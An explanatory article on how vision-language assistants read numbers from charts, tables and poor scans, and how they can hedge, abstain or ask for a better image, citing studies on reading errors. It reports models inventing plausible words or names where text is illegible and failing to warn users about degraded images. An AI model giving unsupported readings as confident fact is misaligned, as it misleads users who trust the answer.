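# How an AI assistant should signal doubt about what it read in an image

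## How an assistant reads an image and what it can do when unsure

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them to read numbers from receipts, charts and scanned pages. The assistant replies in the same fluent prose whether the number was sharp or barely visible, so a wrong reading looks much like a right one. An unsure assistant can hedge, which means answering but saying the answer may be wrong, or abstain, which means declining to answer because the evidence doesn't support one. It can also show the part of the image it relied on, look at that part again, or ask for a better picture. The right choice depends on how the model produces its answer and what is wrong with the evidence.

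An invented example is a one-page A4 sales report scanned at 130 dots per inch. The upper half has a bar chart of units sold in four regions, in thousands, with an axis from 0 to 100, a gridline every 20 and no numbers on the bars. The bar for the East region ends just above the 40 line, near 42. The lower half has a table of revenue by region for the first three quarters of the year, in thousands of dollars. The cell for South in the second quarter contains a 2, a 7, a smudge and a 4. The table lists North's first-quarter revenue as 1,850, but a sentence printed underneath gives it as 1,580.

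### From pixels to words

Software often shrinks the page before the model receives it. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a guide for developers who use Claude, works through an example with a scan of this size, 1075 by 1520 pixels. Claude models divide an image into patches 28 pixels square, and each patch uses one visual token (a token is the unit of input that a language model processes; in text it is a word or part of one). The page needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens. Models on the standard tier accept at most 1,568, so the software scales the page down to 924 by 1307 pixels. This shrinks a digit in ten-point type from about 13 pixels tall to about 11. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, Claude models from version 4.7 on accept up to 4,784 tokens and take the same page at full size. *Vision* also warns that resizing can make text less legible.

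Image limits differ at other companies. OpenAI uses 32-pixel patches and lets developers choose a level of detail. For GPT-6 Astra, the "original" setting keeps most images at their original size, while "low" shrinks them to fit a 512-pixel square, which would reduce the sales page to a third of its width and the digits in its table to about 4 pixels. Google's *Media resolution* lists a budget of 280 to 2,240 tokens per image for Gemini 3 and 4 and recommends the medium or high setting for reading charts and dense documents.

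These settings matter because models fail to read text below a certain size. *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) tested 20 commercial and open models on text that people had filmed while walking backwards away from it. Accuracy began to fall when the letters were about 20 pixels tall. Most models could still read clean, computer-drawn letters down to about 5 pixels, but at 4 pixels GPT-6 Astra got only 27% of characters right. An office scan presumably falls between these two conditions. A user can therefore see a readable table while the model works from a copy with illegible digits.

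Next, a neural network called the vision encoder turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes what the patch contains. Many designs then merge neighbouring patches to save computation. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's open model Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages these into 256 visual tokens, each covering an area 56 pixels square. If the axis of the sales chart were 560 pixels tall in that image, one token would cover ten units of it. The embedding can still carry information about where inside that area the bar stops, so the model is not limited to steps of ten, but it can tell 42 from 44 only if the averaging preserves the difference. Some models first cut a large image into tiles and encode each tile separately. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) notes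 that patches in different tiles cannot exchange information during encoding, so only the language model can later connect a bar in one tile with its axis labels in another.

A small network, the projector, converts the visual tokens into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the answer one token at a time. In symbols:

âᵢ ~ P(aᵢ | â₁, …, âᵢ₋₁; V, T)

Here V is the set of visual tokens, T is the user's question, and â₁ to âᵢ₋₁ are the tokens of the answer so far. For each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the system picks one. Suppose it has written "East sold about 4". The next digit might be 2 with probability 0.95, or 2 with probability 0.4 and 3 with probability 0.35. The user gets "42" either way. A developer can sometimes obtain these probabilities, but how closely they track the truth, known as calibration,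 is a separate matter.

The formula also shows where guesses come from. The probability of the next token depends on the image, but also on everything the model learned in training about which words tend to follow which. Researchers call this learned expectation a prior. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, measured the pull of each side with pictures that defy expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder where a parrot would be usual. They blurred the pictures or added noise in steps and fitted this equation for eleven open models:

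logit P(image wins) = a log τ − bπ + c

The left side is the log-odds that the model's answer follows the picture, τ is the clarity of the picture, and π is how strongly the model favours the expected answer when it gets no picture. Both weights, a and b, were reliably above zero on ten of the eleven models. When the researchers applied their strongest blur at the size the model receives, the share of answers that followed the picture fell by 20 to 48 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also followed the picture less as its clarity fell. The two factors together explained only 3 to 10% of the variation between items in the open models, so the equation describes a tendency and cannot predict a single answer. The pictures also showed odd scenes, not tables. Still, the tendency is a concern for the smudged cell in the sales report, because a model is most likely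 to replace the printed digit with a plausible one when the evidence is poor.

### How older text recognition differs

Optical character recognition, or OCR, is the older technology for turning scans into text. A typical modern engine finds the lines of text on a page, moves along each line in small steps and scores every character in its alphabet against the shapes it meets. It then outputs the best-scoring sequence, often with help from its own language model, and keeps the scores with the result. Wajer (2020), in *OCR at the Internet Archive with Tesseract and hOCR*, describes how the Archive stores each word of a scanned book with its position on the page and a confidence score, and keeps a second file with the same detail for single characters. An engine like this would probably output some digit for the smudge, with a low score, and a program could send that cell to a person for checking.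 The scores are fallible, since a wrong character can score high and a right one low. OCR also can't estimate the height of an unlabelled bar.

Scrambled text helps show how much vision-language models and OCR engines each rely on expectation. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) printed Ancient Greek and Arabic passages with the characters out of order and asked five open vision-language models and two OCR engines to copy them exactly. In Greek, the median character error rate rose by 13 to 42 percentage points for the vision-language models and by 3 to 6 points for the engines. The increase was also larger for the vision-language models in Arabic. The models may have been "repairing" the text into something more likely, or they may cope badly with unfamiliar sequences; the researchers leave both explanations open.

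Relying on context in this way often helps with ordinary text. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 systems on 175 pages from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship. The best vision-language model, Qwen 3.6, had a median character error rate of 1.72%, against 5.74% for the best OCR engine. But the mistakes were of a different kind. Reading an "e" as a "c" on a bad scan is a recognition error, and a reader will often notice the misspelling. Gardella and colleagues use "hallucination" for a word that fits the context but has no visual support on the page, and such a word contains no misspelling to notice. Misread numbers are even harder to catch, because spelling can't reveal that 2,754 was read as 2,784.

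### Four states of evidence

The scan is fine, but the bar for East has no label, so even a sharper scan would allow only an estimate of its value. Someone with a ruler might get to 42, give or take one, and models vary a good deal in how close they come on clean charts. Whether a reader can answer a question about this bar from the page depends on how exact the question is. They can tell whether East sold more than 40,000 units, but not exactly how many it sold.

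Damage has made the third digit in the South cell illegible. The other three digits are clear, so the value lies between 2,704 and 2,794, which is precise enough for many purposes. West's fourth-quarter revenue is absent because the table stops at the third quarter. North's first-quarter revenue is contradictory, since the page gives two legible figures and no reason to prefer either.

Researchers often group such cases into a single category. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) count a question as answerable if the evidence unambiguously supports at least one answer, and as unanswerable otherwise, including when several answers are equally defensible. The model should give the right answer in the first case and say "I don't know" in the second. Their results suggest that models respond differently to different cases within the second category. GPT-5, Claude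 Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 2.5-32B-VL tended to abstain when evidence was missing, but tried to reconcile damaged or contradictory evidence into an answer. A bare "I don't know" is also a poor reply to half of the sales page, because it leaves out three legible digits in one cell and two legible figures for North.

Interest in unanswerable image questions goes back to VizWiz, a phone app released in 2011 that let blind people take a photograph, speak a question about it and get an answer from a sighted person. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, turned 31,173 of these questions into a public dataset and collected ten new answers to each. The people answering could write "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor, or "unanswerable" if the picture did not contain the answer. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the ten answers were one of these two labels.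 For example, one person asked what type of pills these were, but the photograph was too poor to tell. Another asked for an expiration date that the photograph did not show. Makers of other datasets had to add unanswerable questions on purpose, as *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) points out, whereas these arose because the photographers could not check their own pictures. The two labels correspond roughly to illegible and absent evidence. VizWiz had no label for a value readable only to the nearest few units, or for conflicting figures.

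### Reading errors and reasoning errors

Suppose the user asks how far East fell short of a target of 60,000 units. If the model reads the bar as 52 instead of 42 and answers 8,000, it has made a reading error, a mistake about what the image shows. If it correctly reads 42 but answers 28,000, it has made a reasoning error, because it subtracted wrongly. A sharper image could prevent only the reading error.

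Some failures are hard to classify as errors in reading or errors after it. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) reports cases in which models answered every test question about the visual evidence correctly and still got the final answer wrong. Rewording the accompanying text to push less strongly towards the expected answer, while keeping the visual facts the same, could change the final answer without changing the answers about the image. By the definitions above, this mistake comes after the reading, but the user sees only a wrong statement about the picture. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) notes that most remedies, including cropping and zooming, assume that the model cannot yet use the relevant evidence. These remedies may miss the cause when the model has the evidence but still follows its prior. If an assistant lists its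 readings before it calculates, the user can at least compare them with the page.

### What the assistant can reply

The sales page gives an occasion for each of the six responses.

| Response | Question | Sample reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | Did East sell more than 40,000 units? | "Yes. The bar for East ends above the 40 line." |
| Hedge | How many units did East sell? | "About 42,000. The bar has no label, so I estimated this from its height and could be off by one or two thousand." |
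| Abstention | What was West's revenue in the fourth quarter? | "The page doesn't give it. The table stops at the third quarter." |
| Showing the region | What was North's revenue in the first quarter? | "The table has $1,850,000 and the sentence below it has $1,580,000. I've put a box around both." |
| Looking again at a crop | What was South's revenue in the second quarter? | "I enlarged that cell. It starts with 2,7 and ends in 4, but I still can't read the third digit." |
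| Asking for a better image | The same question, after the crop has failed | "Could you rescan that row at a higher resolution, or photograph it up close?" |

The first three options require only text, and a rule for choosing among them has to weigh the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of a useless one. The other three involve the image again, and each has a practical drawback.

Showing the region means marking the evidence region, the part of the image the answer rests on, usually with a box. Claude can return pixel coordinates for tables and chart elements, but they refer to the resized copy of the image that the model received. On the standard tier, a table cell 1,200 pixels down the original scan is about 1,032 pixels down the resized copy. A program that draws the box on the original without converting the coordinates will place it some 170 pixels too high, around the wrong row.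 Anthropic describes the coordinates as approximate even when converted correctly.

A crop helps most when the detail was in the user's file and resizing removed it. Tang and Shin found that performance on blurred text improved substantially when models could reason over the image in several steps, though this took one to seven minutes per image. Cropping can also do harm. When Vankadaru and DuTell cropped their odd pictures to the surprising object, seven of the nine open models tested this way followed the picture less often, and none did so reliably more often. Anthropic advises against cutting away important context just to enlarge the text. In a table, that context includes the row and column headings, without which a partly read number such as 2,7?4 could belong to any region.

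Asking for a better image puts work on the user, so the request should name the part that needs to be clearer. A new scan is worth requesting when the original scan caused the damage. If the smudge is on the paper itself, a new scan will show it too, and the user would do better to look for the spreadsheet behind the report. For West's fourth quarter, the only useful request is for a different document.

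## Reading values from clean charts and tables

### How precise a reading can be

The East bar in the sales report has no number on it, so an assistant has to work out its value from its height. How exact the answer can be depends on the size of the chart and on how closely the model can place the top of the bar. On an axis with even spacing:

error in value = error in pixels × (axis range ÷ axis height in pixels)

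Suppose the axis from 0 to 100 is 400 pixels tall in the image the model receives. Each pixel then represents 0.25 units, or 250 sales, because the chart counts in thousands. A model that places the top of the bar 4 pixels too high or too low is off by 1 unit. If software first halves the image's height, each pixel represents 0.5 units, and the same 4-pixel error puts the reading off by 2 units.

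The precision of a reading is the margin within which the true value should lie, in this case 1 unit either way. "About 42" is a fair description of a bar that may end anywhere from 41 to 43, but "42.3" is too precise. To choose 42.3 over 42.2 or 42.4, a reader would have to place the top of the bar to within 0.05 units, a fifth of a pixel. A model can easily write the extra digit anyway, and the user may well take it as a sign that the bar had a label.

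The usual test is more lenient. ChartQA, a 2022 dataset, is a standard benchmark for answering questions about images of charts. Its official scoring counts a numeric answer as right if it falls within 5% of the true value, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*. For a bar at 42, it accepts anything from 39.9 to 44.1, or 8.4 pixels either way. An answer of 39.9 would pass even though the bar plainly ends above the 40 line. The margin also grows with the value, from less than one pixel for a bar at 4 to 18 pixels for a bar at 90, although the top of a short bar is no easier to place. A model's ChartQA score is therefore a poor guide to whether "give or take one" is an accurate margin.

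*Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents MeasureBench, a test with 2,442 questions about gauges, rulers, meters and other instruments. Annotators set an accepted interval for each photograph, such as 245 ± 5 ml for a measuring cylinder or 64 ± 2 psi for a pressure gauge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 18 models, read 80.2% of the photographed digital displays correctly, but only 31.5% of the dials and 21.9% of the straight scales. Reading printed digits and judging a position against a scale are evidently different skills, and reading the East bar requires the second.

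Even small models can read very simple charts exactly. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) asked two open models 5,932 questions about plain vertical bars, on axes that went no higher than 60. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the exact value 97.6% of the time and InternVL3.5-8B 97.3%. InternVL received images only 448 pixels square, so if the axis filled half that height, each unit was about 4 pixels tall, as in the sales chart. But the prompt asked for a whole number, which rules out most of the near misses that are possible with a chart of real sales.

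Niu and colleagues also changed one thing at a time in each chart. When they made the target bar one tick taller or shorter, both models got the old and new versions right in about 95% of pairs. When they changed the scale of the axis, Qwen got both versions right in only 72% of pairs and InternVL in 85%. The pixel arithmetic doesn't account for this kind of mistake. A model that reads the top of the sales axis as 120 instead of 100 will read every bar 20% too high, even if it locates the top of each bar accurately.

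### Which charts cause the most trouble

In *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026) built a harder test, WB-ChartExtract, from World Bank figures. It has 1,000 charts with no printed values, and a model must return the whole data table behind each one. Each data point earns credit for how well its labels match and how close its value is, and missing or invented points lower the score. A score of 95 out of 100 doesn't mean 95% of the readings were exact.

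| Chart type | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped bars | 95.18 | 67.91 |
| Stacked bars | 89.39 | 69.67 |
| Lines | 87.68 | 38.53 |
| Filled areas | 79.20 | 29.48 |

Part of the gap between bars and the other charts comes from the test's design, since the bar charts covered fewer years and had fewer points to misread. Geometry probably explains some of it too. The value of a segment in the middle of a stack is the height of its top edge minus that of its bottom edge, so a model that can be off by 1 unit on each edge can be off by 2 on the segment. Stacked areas have the same problem, and their sloping edges are probably harder to read.

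Berkane and colleagues conclude that the main failure is in reading precise numbers, not chart structure. Their own breakdown is less clear-cut, with wrong values accounting for 19 to 40% of the total, missing points for 22 to 42%, and wrong labels for at most 1.4%. Wrong values matter more to someone who asks about a single bar, though. GPT-5.1 lost 22.8% to wrong values and another 10.1% to points that weren't in the chart.

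WB-ChartExtract has no pie charts, but Berkane and colleagues also ran the models on ChartQA, where GPT-5.1 scored 93.53 on vertical bars and 51.43 on pies. Many ChartQA charts have their values printed on them, which may have raised the bar score. Pie scores were also low in *Do MLLMs See What We See?* (2026), which used a visualization literacy test with 12 chart types. Claude answered 46.7% of the pie chart questions correctly and Qwen 66.7%. The other chart type with low scores was stacked bars, at 72% for Claude and 52% for Qwen. Qwen got every area chart question right, although area charts were the hardest type in WB-ChartExtract. A question about a trend or a peak needs much less precision than a full table of values, so accuracy depends as much on the question as on the chart type.

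Pie charts are probably hard to read because they have no axis to measure against and each slice has two edges. A lack of pixels can't explain the difficulty. On a pie with a radius of 100 pixels, one percentage point takes up 6.3 pixels of the rim, which is more than one unit gets on the sales axis.

*Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026) describes several features that cause errors on charts that are otherwise easy to read. Models tended to flatten sudden spikes in line charts, were less accurate on pie slices larger than half the pie, and overestimated small values near the centre of radar charts. They often misread bars of zero height and the bars that followed. On axes that ran above 100,000, they frequently miscounted the digits, which makes the answer wrong by a factor of ten.

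The flattened spikes look like another case of a model's expectations overriding the picture. Lin and colleagues found a similar bias towards familiar numbers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers clustered at multiples of ten, although the true readings didn't, and the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the time as 10:10 for 73% of the photographed clocks. A reading of exactly 40 for the East bar would therefore be somewhat suspect.

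### Errors in reading and errors after it

A wrong answer to a chart question may come from a misread bar or from bad arithmetic. Wang and colleagues separated the two with 1,077 questions that they built from ChartQA charts, each about the sum, difference or order of two values. They gave five open models three versions of every question. In the first, the model only had to list the two values. In the second, it had to solve the problem from the correct values, without the chart. In the third, it had to answer directly from the chart.

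The models listed both values correctly for 75.5 to 90.3% of the questions and solved 86.8 to 99.5% when they had the right values, but they answered only 58.0 to 66.6% correctly from the chart. Depending on the model, 40.2 to 75.6% of the wrong answers from the chart came on questions where the model had read both bars correctly and had also done the sum correctly when it had the right values.

These questions probably exaggerate the problem. When Wang and colleagues tested two of the models on 443 ChartQA questions written by people, such failures made up 23.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors, down from 40.2% on the constructed questions, and 13.3% of Molmo2-O-7B's, down from 65.5%.

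Developers who want an assistant to list its readings before it calculates may do better to make the reading a separate step than to ask for it in the same reply. When the researchers gave a model the problem again in a second request, along with its own list of values, accuracy rose by 11.6 to 25 points. Asking for the values first within a single prompt raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy only from 65.7% to 66.7%. On the original ChartQA questions, a prompt to reason step by step lowered its accuracy from 86.7% to 78.6%.

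Larger models misread charts too. In *DATAVISTA*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on data videos, which tell a story through animated charts, and examined 120 wrong answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. They attributed 47.5% to perception, 42.5% to reasoning and 10% to misunderstood instructions. Most of the perception errors were misread values or text. In one, the model gave the first three years' sales of the Nintendo Wii as 45 million when the figure was about 20 million. Only one error (0.8%) came from arithmetic. The most common reasoning error was misjudging whether a fact supported a claim. Many of the questions were about causes and arguments, so reading errors would probably make up a larger share if a user asked only for numbers.

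On crowded pages, finding the right spot can be harder than reading it. Chubarova, Kuleshova and colleagues (2026), in *BEAR-Bench*, wrote 1,000 questions about dense business and scientific pages and sorted the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro into five kinds:

- picking the wrong place or object
- miscounting
- misreading text, numbers or colours
- taking a wrong value from a chart
- errors of meaning, logic or arithmetic

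In a sample of 62 wrong answers, the first and third kinds accounted for most of the failures. The researchers chose the sample for variety and allowed several labels per answer, so the exact shares mean little. When they halved the width and height of a page, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B fell from 49.6% to 33.0%. At a quarter of the original width and height, it fell to 4.7%. The more likely cause is small text that the model could no longer read, since doubling the margin of error on bar heights could hardly lower accuracy that much.

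A model can also reach the right answer from a wrong reading. Lin and colleagues describe how Gemini 2.5 Pro read a measuring cylinder. The model counted four small lines between 60 and 70, which makes each step 2 ml, and placed the liquid at the third line, at 66 ml. That was the correct answer, but only because the model had the subdivisions wrong and then made a second mistake that cancelled out the first.

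The same thing can happen when someone asks for the difference between two values in a chart. Suppose East is 42 and North is 70. A model that reads both bars 5 units too high gets 47 and 75 but still reports the correct gap of 28. A test that scores only final answers will count this as a success, and a developer who relies on it to decide when to trust the model will trust the model too much. Scoring the values as well would expose the mistake. Wang and colleagues did this with models they had trained to write down the values first, and found that 2.7 to 6.3% of the correct answers on their ChartQA questions were based on wrong values.

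### Rows, columns and units in tables

A table prints its numbers, so the pixel arithmetic doesn't apply, but a model that copies the wrong number can be far off. *MERIT* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on images of tables from five datasets. GPT-5.5 averaged 87.0% correct, Gemini 3.5 Flash 86.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 83.6%.

To see how much of the difficulty lies in reading, Jiang and colleagues connected different vision encoders to one small language model and tested each combination on questions about financial reports. With a general-purpose encoder, the model answered 57.8% correctly from the image. This rose to 79.8% when the researchers supplied the correct facts, so removing the need to find and read the cells eliminated about half of the errors. With an encoder that had extra training on documents and tables, the model answered 72.2% correctly from the image alone,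 but it did no better than with the first encoder when the researchers supplied the facts.

*CoReTab* (2026) attributes a larger share of errors to reading. Of 100 wrong answers to table questions, 72 came from extracting the wrong cell contents, mainly because of small text in large tables or awkward layouts, and 22 came from faulty arithmetic logic.

Models often read a cell correctly but choose the wrong cell. *TABVERSE* (2026) reports that in many lookup errors, the model chose the correct column but the wrong row. In another common error, models counted the header as a row and shifted every row below it by one. Both errors were more common with images of tables than with text versions. *ViTaB-A* (2026), which tested whether models could cite the cells that support an answer, found instead that models identified the right row about 1.3 to 2 times as often as the right column. The tasks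 differ, so both findings may hold, and a model could get either the row or the column wrong. In the sales report, a slip of one row would return South's revenue for North's. The error would be hard to notice because the number would be in the table, clearly legible and of a believable size.

An assistant can read the digits correctly and still get the unit wrong. *ParseBench-2* (2026) lists errors that software can make when converting a chart into a table, including one example where the numbers are right but the note says "Values in USD thousands" for a chart in millions. Other examples include swapped category labels and values taken from a neighbouring chart with the same layout. A unit error could easily happen with the sales report, whose table is in thousands of dollars. Without the note giving that unit, North's 1,850 would be read as $1,850 instead of $1.85 million. Lin and colleagues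 found that units were much easier to read than values on instruments, with Gemini 2.5 Pro getting 96.2% of units and 30.7% of values right in photographs. But an instrument usually has its unit on its face, while a table may give the unit only once, in a heading far from the cell.

### Whether repeated readings expose an error

A developer can ask a model for the same value several times and treat disagreement as a warning. Berkane and colleagues ran TinyChart, a small model that specializes in charts, 20 times on each WB-ChartExtract chart. For 99.4% of the charts, at least one run gave a different table. They then combined repeated runs from several models by taking the median for each cell, and measured the spread as

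u = median of |v − m| ÷ |m|

where v is each reading and m is the median reading. If five runs put East at 41, 42, 42, 43 and 52, the median is 42, the typical deviation is 1, and u is about 2.4%. The stray 52 has no effect on either number.

Taking the median raised the score of Seed 1.6 Flash from 35.08 to 43.17 and that of Qwen3-VL from 52.91 to 56.23. The spread was less useful as a guide to error. Charts with more spread tended to have lower scores, with a rank correlation between −0.30 and −0.37 (−1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is no relation). This correlation is for whole charts, so it doesn't show how likely a particular cell is to be wrong.

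*Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested how well agreement separates right from wrong among single answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on computer-drawn charts. It measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Agreement among repeated answers to the same image reached 0.705, and agreement across eight redrawn versions of the chart, with the same data in different styles, reached 0.788. Both are useful, but 97 of the 900 answers were stable across the redrawn charts and still wrong, mostly on pie charts and arithmetic questions.

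The model that reads every bar 20% too high will put East at 50.4 instead of 42 in any colour or font. Khanbayov and Kurban propose changing the data by a known amount and checking whether the answer changes to match. Doubling the data won't expose this error, since the reading also doubles, from 50.4 to 100.8. Adding 30 exposes it because the bar now stands at 72 and the model reads 86.4, when a consistent reader would have gone from 50.4 to 80.4. If the model is instead off by a constant amount, doubling exposes the error but adding doesn't. In theory, the two edits together catch any mix of these errors, though in practice the method tolerates differences of up to 5%.

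With these and a few other edits, the method flagged 53.6% of the stable errors, but it also flagged 14% of correct answers. It needs the data behind the chart, which someone with only a scan doesn't have. For a scanned chart, disagreement between readings is a good reason to hedge, but agreement is weak evidence that the value is right.

### When to give a range

An assistant can give a single value when the number is printed and legible. For an unlabelled mark, the margin of error depends on the chart and on what the user wants to know.

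| Question | Suitable answer |
|---|---|
| A value printed on a bar or in a cell | The exact value, with its row, column and unit |
| Whether a bar passes a gridline that it clearly clears | Yes or no |
| The value of an unlabelled bar | A rounded value with a margin, such as 42 give or take 1 |
| The gap between two unlabelled bars, or one segment of a stack | A range about twice as wide |
| An unlabelled point on a dense line or area chart, or an unlabelled pie slice | A wide range, or only a comparison with a clearly larger or smaller value |

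The margin of 1 for the East bar assumes a reading error of 4 pixels. A developer would have to measure a given model's actual error on charts with known values, and it will be larger for stacked areas and pies than for plain bars.

Comparisons need the same check. If each reading may be off by 1, bars read as 42 and 43 could be in either order. An assistant can safely say which bar is taller without a caveat only when the gap exceeds the two margins of error combined. Hutchinson, Jianu and colleagues (2025), in *Chart Question Answering from Real-World Analytical Narratives*, found that GPT-4.1 correctly answered 76.5% of multiple-choice questions about single values but only 50% of comparison questions. There were just 22 comparison questions, many of the charts had several views, and the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-32B did slightly better on comparisons than on values. Comparisons may therefore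 not be harder in general, but the GPT-4.1 result is a reason not to assume they are easier.

Stating the row, column and unit next to a value lets the user find the cell and check it. This helps with errors that a range doesn't protect against, such as reading the wrong row, leaving out "thousands" or miscounting digits. If the user asks for South's revenue and the model reads North's row, "about 1,850, give or take 10" is as misleading as the bare number, and perhaps more so because it looks careful.

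## Reading poor scans and damaged charts

### Misread marks and unsupported text

A damaged page, unlike a clean chart, may be missing marks the model needs. The model can misrecognise a mark that is still visible, or it can write plausible text that the image contradicts or doesn't support. Gardella and colleagues call the second error a hallucination.

The smudged cell in the sales report, 2,7?4, might originally have read 2,754. If part of the 5 is visible and the model reads it as an 8, the model has made a recognition error. If the smudge hides the digit completely, the image doesn't support any digit the model writes, even a 5. A test that only compares the answer with the original file would count a lucky guess of 5 as a correct reading.

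An assistant may still be able to work the digit out. Suppose the table also prints a second-quarter total of 9,310, and the other three regions have 1,920, 2,105 and 2,531. Then South's revenue is

9,310 − (1,920 + 2,105 + 2,531) = 2,754

The result starts with 2,7 and ends in 4, which agrees with the three legible digits. This check is useful, but it misses some misreadings. If the model misreads 2,531 as 2,631, the result is 2,654, which conflicts with the legible digits and exposes the mistake. But if it misreads 2,531 as 2,561, the result is 2,724, which fits those digits as well as 2,754 does.

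The assistant should report 2,754 as an inference, even if the arithmetic is sound: "I can't read the third digit. The column total implies 2,754, if the other figures are right." This matters most when the user is checking whether the column adds up, because a digit derived from the total will always make it do so. Presenting 2,754 as a reading would hide any error the user was looking for.

The output alone often can't show which kind of mistake a model made, and a fluent but wrong word doesn't prove that the model ignored the page. Karamolegkou and colleagues had three open models transcribe Ancient Greek pages and compared each token's probability with and without the image. In olmOCR-2-7B, fluent but wrong words depended less on the image than confusions between similar characters did. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the fluent errors depended on it more, and in Qwen3-VL-2B there was no clear difference.

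### The Uruguayan archive

The 175 pages that Gardella and colleagues used are mostly typewritten documents from government agencies. The digital copies come from microfilm and are pure black and white, with heavy noise and overlapping marks. When a system accepted free-form instructions, the researchers told it not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" only where the text was unreadable.

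Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode, which works through intermediate steps before answering, had a median character error rate of 1.72% but a mean of 11.17%. A gap this large suggests that the model badly misread a few pages. If nine pages in ten had an error rate of 2%, the rest would need to average about 94% to produce that mean. The OCR engine docTR had a worse median but a slightly better mean, 10.23%. Qwen is probably the better choice for transcribing a single page, but anyone who processes thousands without checking them also has to plan for the pages it badly misreads.

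Some of these are incomplete transcriptions, in which models skipped the beginning, middle or end of a page or got stuck repeating the same few tokens, often after a long row of dots. These failures raise the error rate a lot, and a person who compares the output with the page will probably notice them.

The other three failure modes, including spelling correction, are harder to spot. Qwen 3.6 corrected the typist's "avejas" but kept "permamentes", so a reader can't assume that the model has preserved the typist's spelling or that it has corrected every error.

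Another error is the spurious addition, text that matches nothing on the page. Badly damaged areas seem to be a strong trigger. For one area with no recoverable text, most of the models wrote plausible words instead of "[ilegible]". Different models wrote different words, which suggests they came from the models' priors and not from traces of ink. Models also added names to lists of people, sometimes where the print was clear. In an archive used to investigate human rights abuses, an added name could place someone in a file that never mentioned them.

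The last kind of error is semantic substitution, in which a model swaps a word for another of the same type, such as one person's name for another's or one country for another. In most of the examples Gardella and colleagues show, the original word is clearly legible, so damage can't explain these errors, and a better scan might not prevent them.

Changed names and dates barely affect the character error rate because of how it is calculated:

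CER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

S, D and I are the numbers of characters one must substitute, delete and insert to turn the output into the correct text, which has N characters. Suppose a page has 2,000 characters. Misreading "1973" as "1975" adds one error, or 0.05%. Misreading "Paraguay" as "Uruguay" adds three, or 0.15%. If the model gets everything right except for leaving out 40 accents, its error rate is 2%, ten times the rate for the wrong date and wrong country together. Gardella and colleagues therefore suggest scoring names, dates and identifiers separately. They didn't count how often each failure occurred, so their examples show that fluent, low-error transcriptions can contain false facts, but not how many do.

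### Legible text that models rewrite

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) measured one of these failures under controlled conditions. They distinguish between filling in hidden characters, which the KIE-HVQA dataset tests, and replacing characters that are legible but unlikely. To test the second, they produced 1,455 sharp pages in English, Chinese and Korean and altered about 5% of the characters, for example by shuffling the letters inside some words. They then asked 15 systems to extract the text.

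Some systems replace a scrambled word with the intended one, writing "standard" where the page has "sdanartd". On the English pages with shuffled letters, these replacements made up 59% of olmOCR-2-7B's errors on the altered words and 24% of GPT-5.4-mini's. Gemini 3 Flash and two OCR engines made none. The error is therefore common in vision-language models, but not all of them make it.

The alterations also led to more errors in the words around them. Qwen3-VL-4B misread 0.40% of words on the original English pages, but 2.93% of the unaltered words on pages that also contained shuffled ones. If scan damage has a similar effect, a bad patch could make a model less reliable on the clean text nearby.

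Models may be less likely to restore numbers than words. When Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read single highlighted words, it restored 4.9% of those with shuffled letters and 6.0% of those with look-alike letters, but none of those with random replacement letters. A random string has no familiar word for the model to substitute, and the same is true of a number such as 2,754. But the researchers didn't alter any numbers, and models do favour familiar values when they read clocks and gauges.

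Lee and colleagues found that telling Qwen3-VL-4B to copy everything exactly and correct nothing helped somewhat. The instruction cut the extra word errors caused by shuffling from 2.04 to 1.07 percentage points, but the error rate on the original pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%. A developer who needs exact copies of damaged text might accept that tradeoff, but it makes less sense for clean pages.

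### Charts with blur, noise and missing parts

*Losing the Plot* (Shin, Sampson and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on deliberately damaged charts. Newer models have since replaced all three. The paper's dataset, CHART NOISe, starts from 100 charts with one multiple-choice question each. The questions follow the style of Korea's university entrance exam and ask which statement about the chart is false. The researchers applied ten types of corruption, such as blur, noise and JPEG compression, at a minor and a major level.

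The researchers also counted how often a model asked for clarification or pointed out that the image was poor. ChatGPT-4o did so in 55 of 600 answers about blurred charts and in none of 1,400 about charts with other corruptions. It gave no warning about charts with major pixelation, even though the pixelation lowered its accuracy from 70% to 55%.

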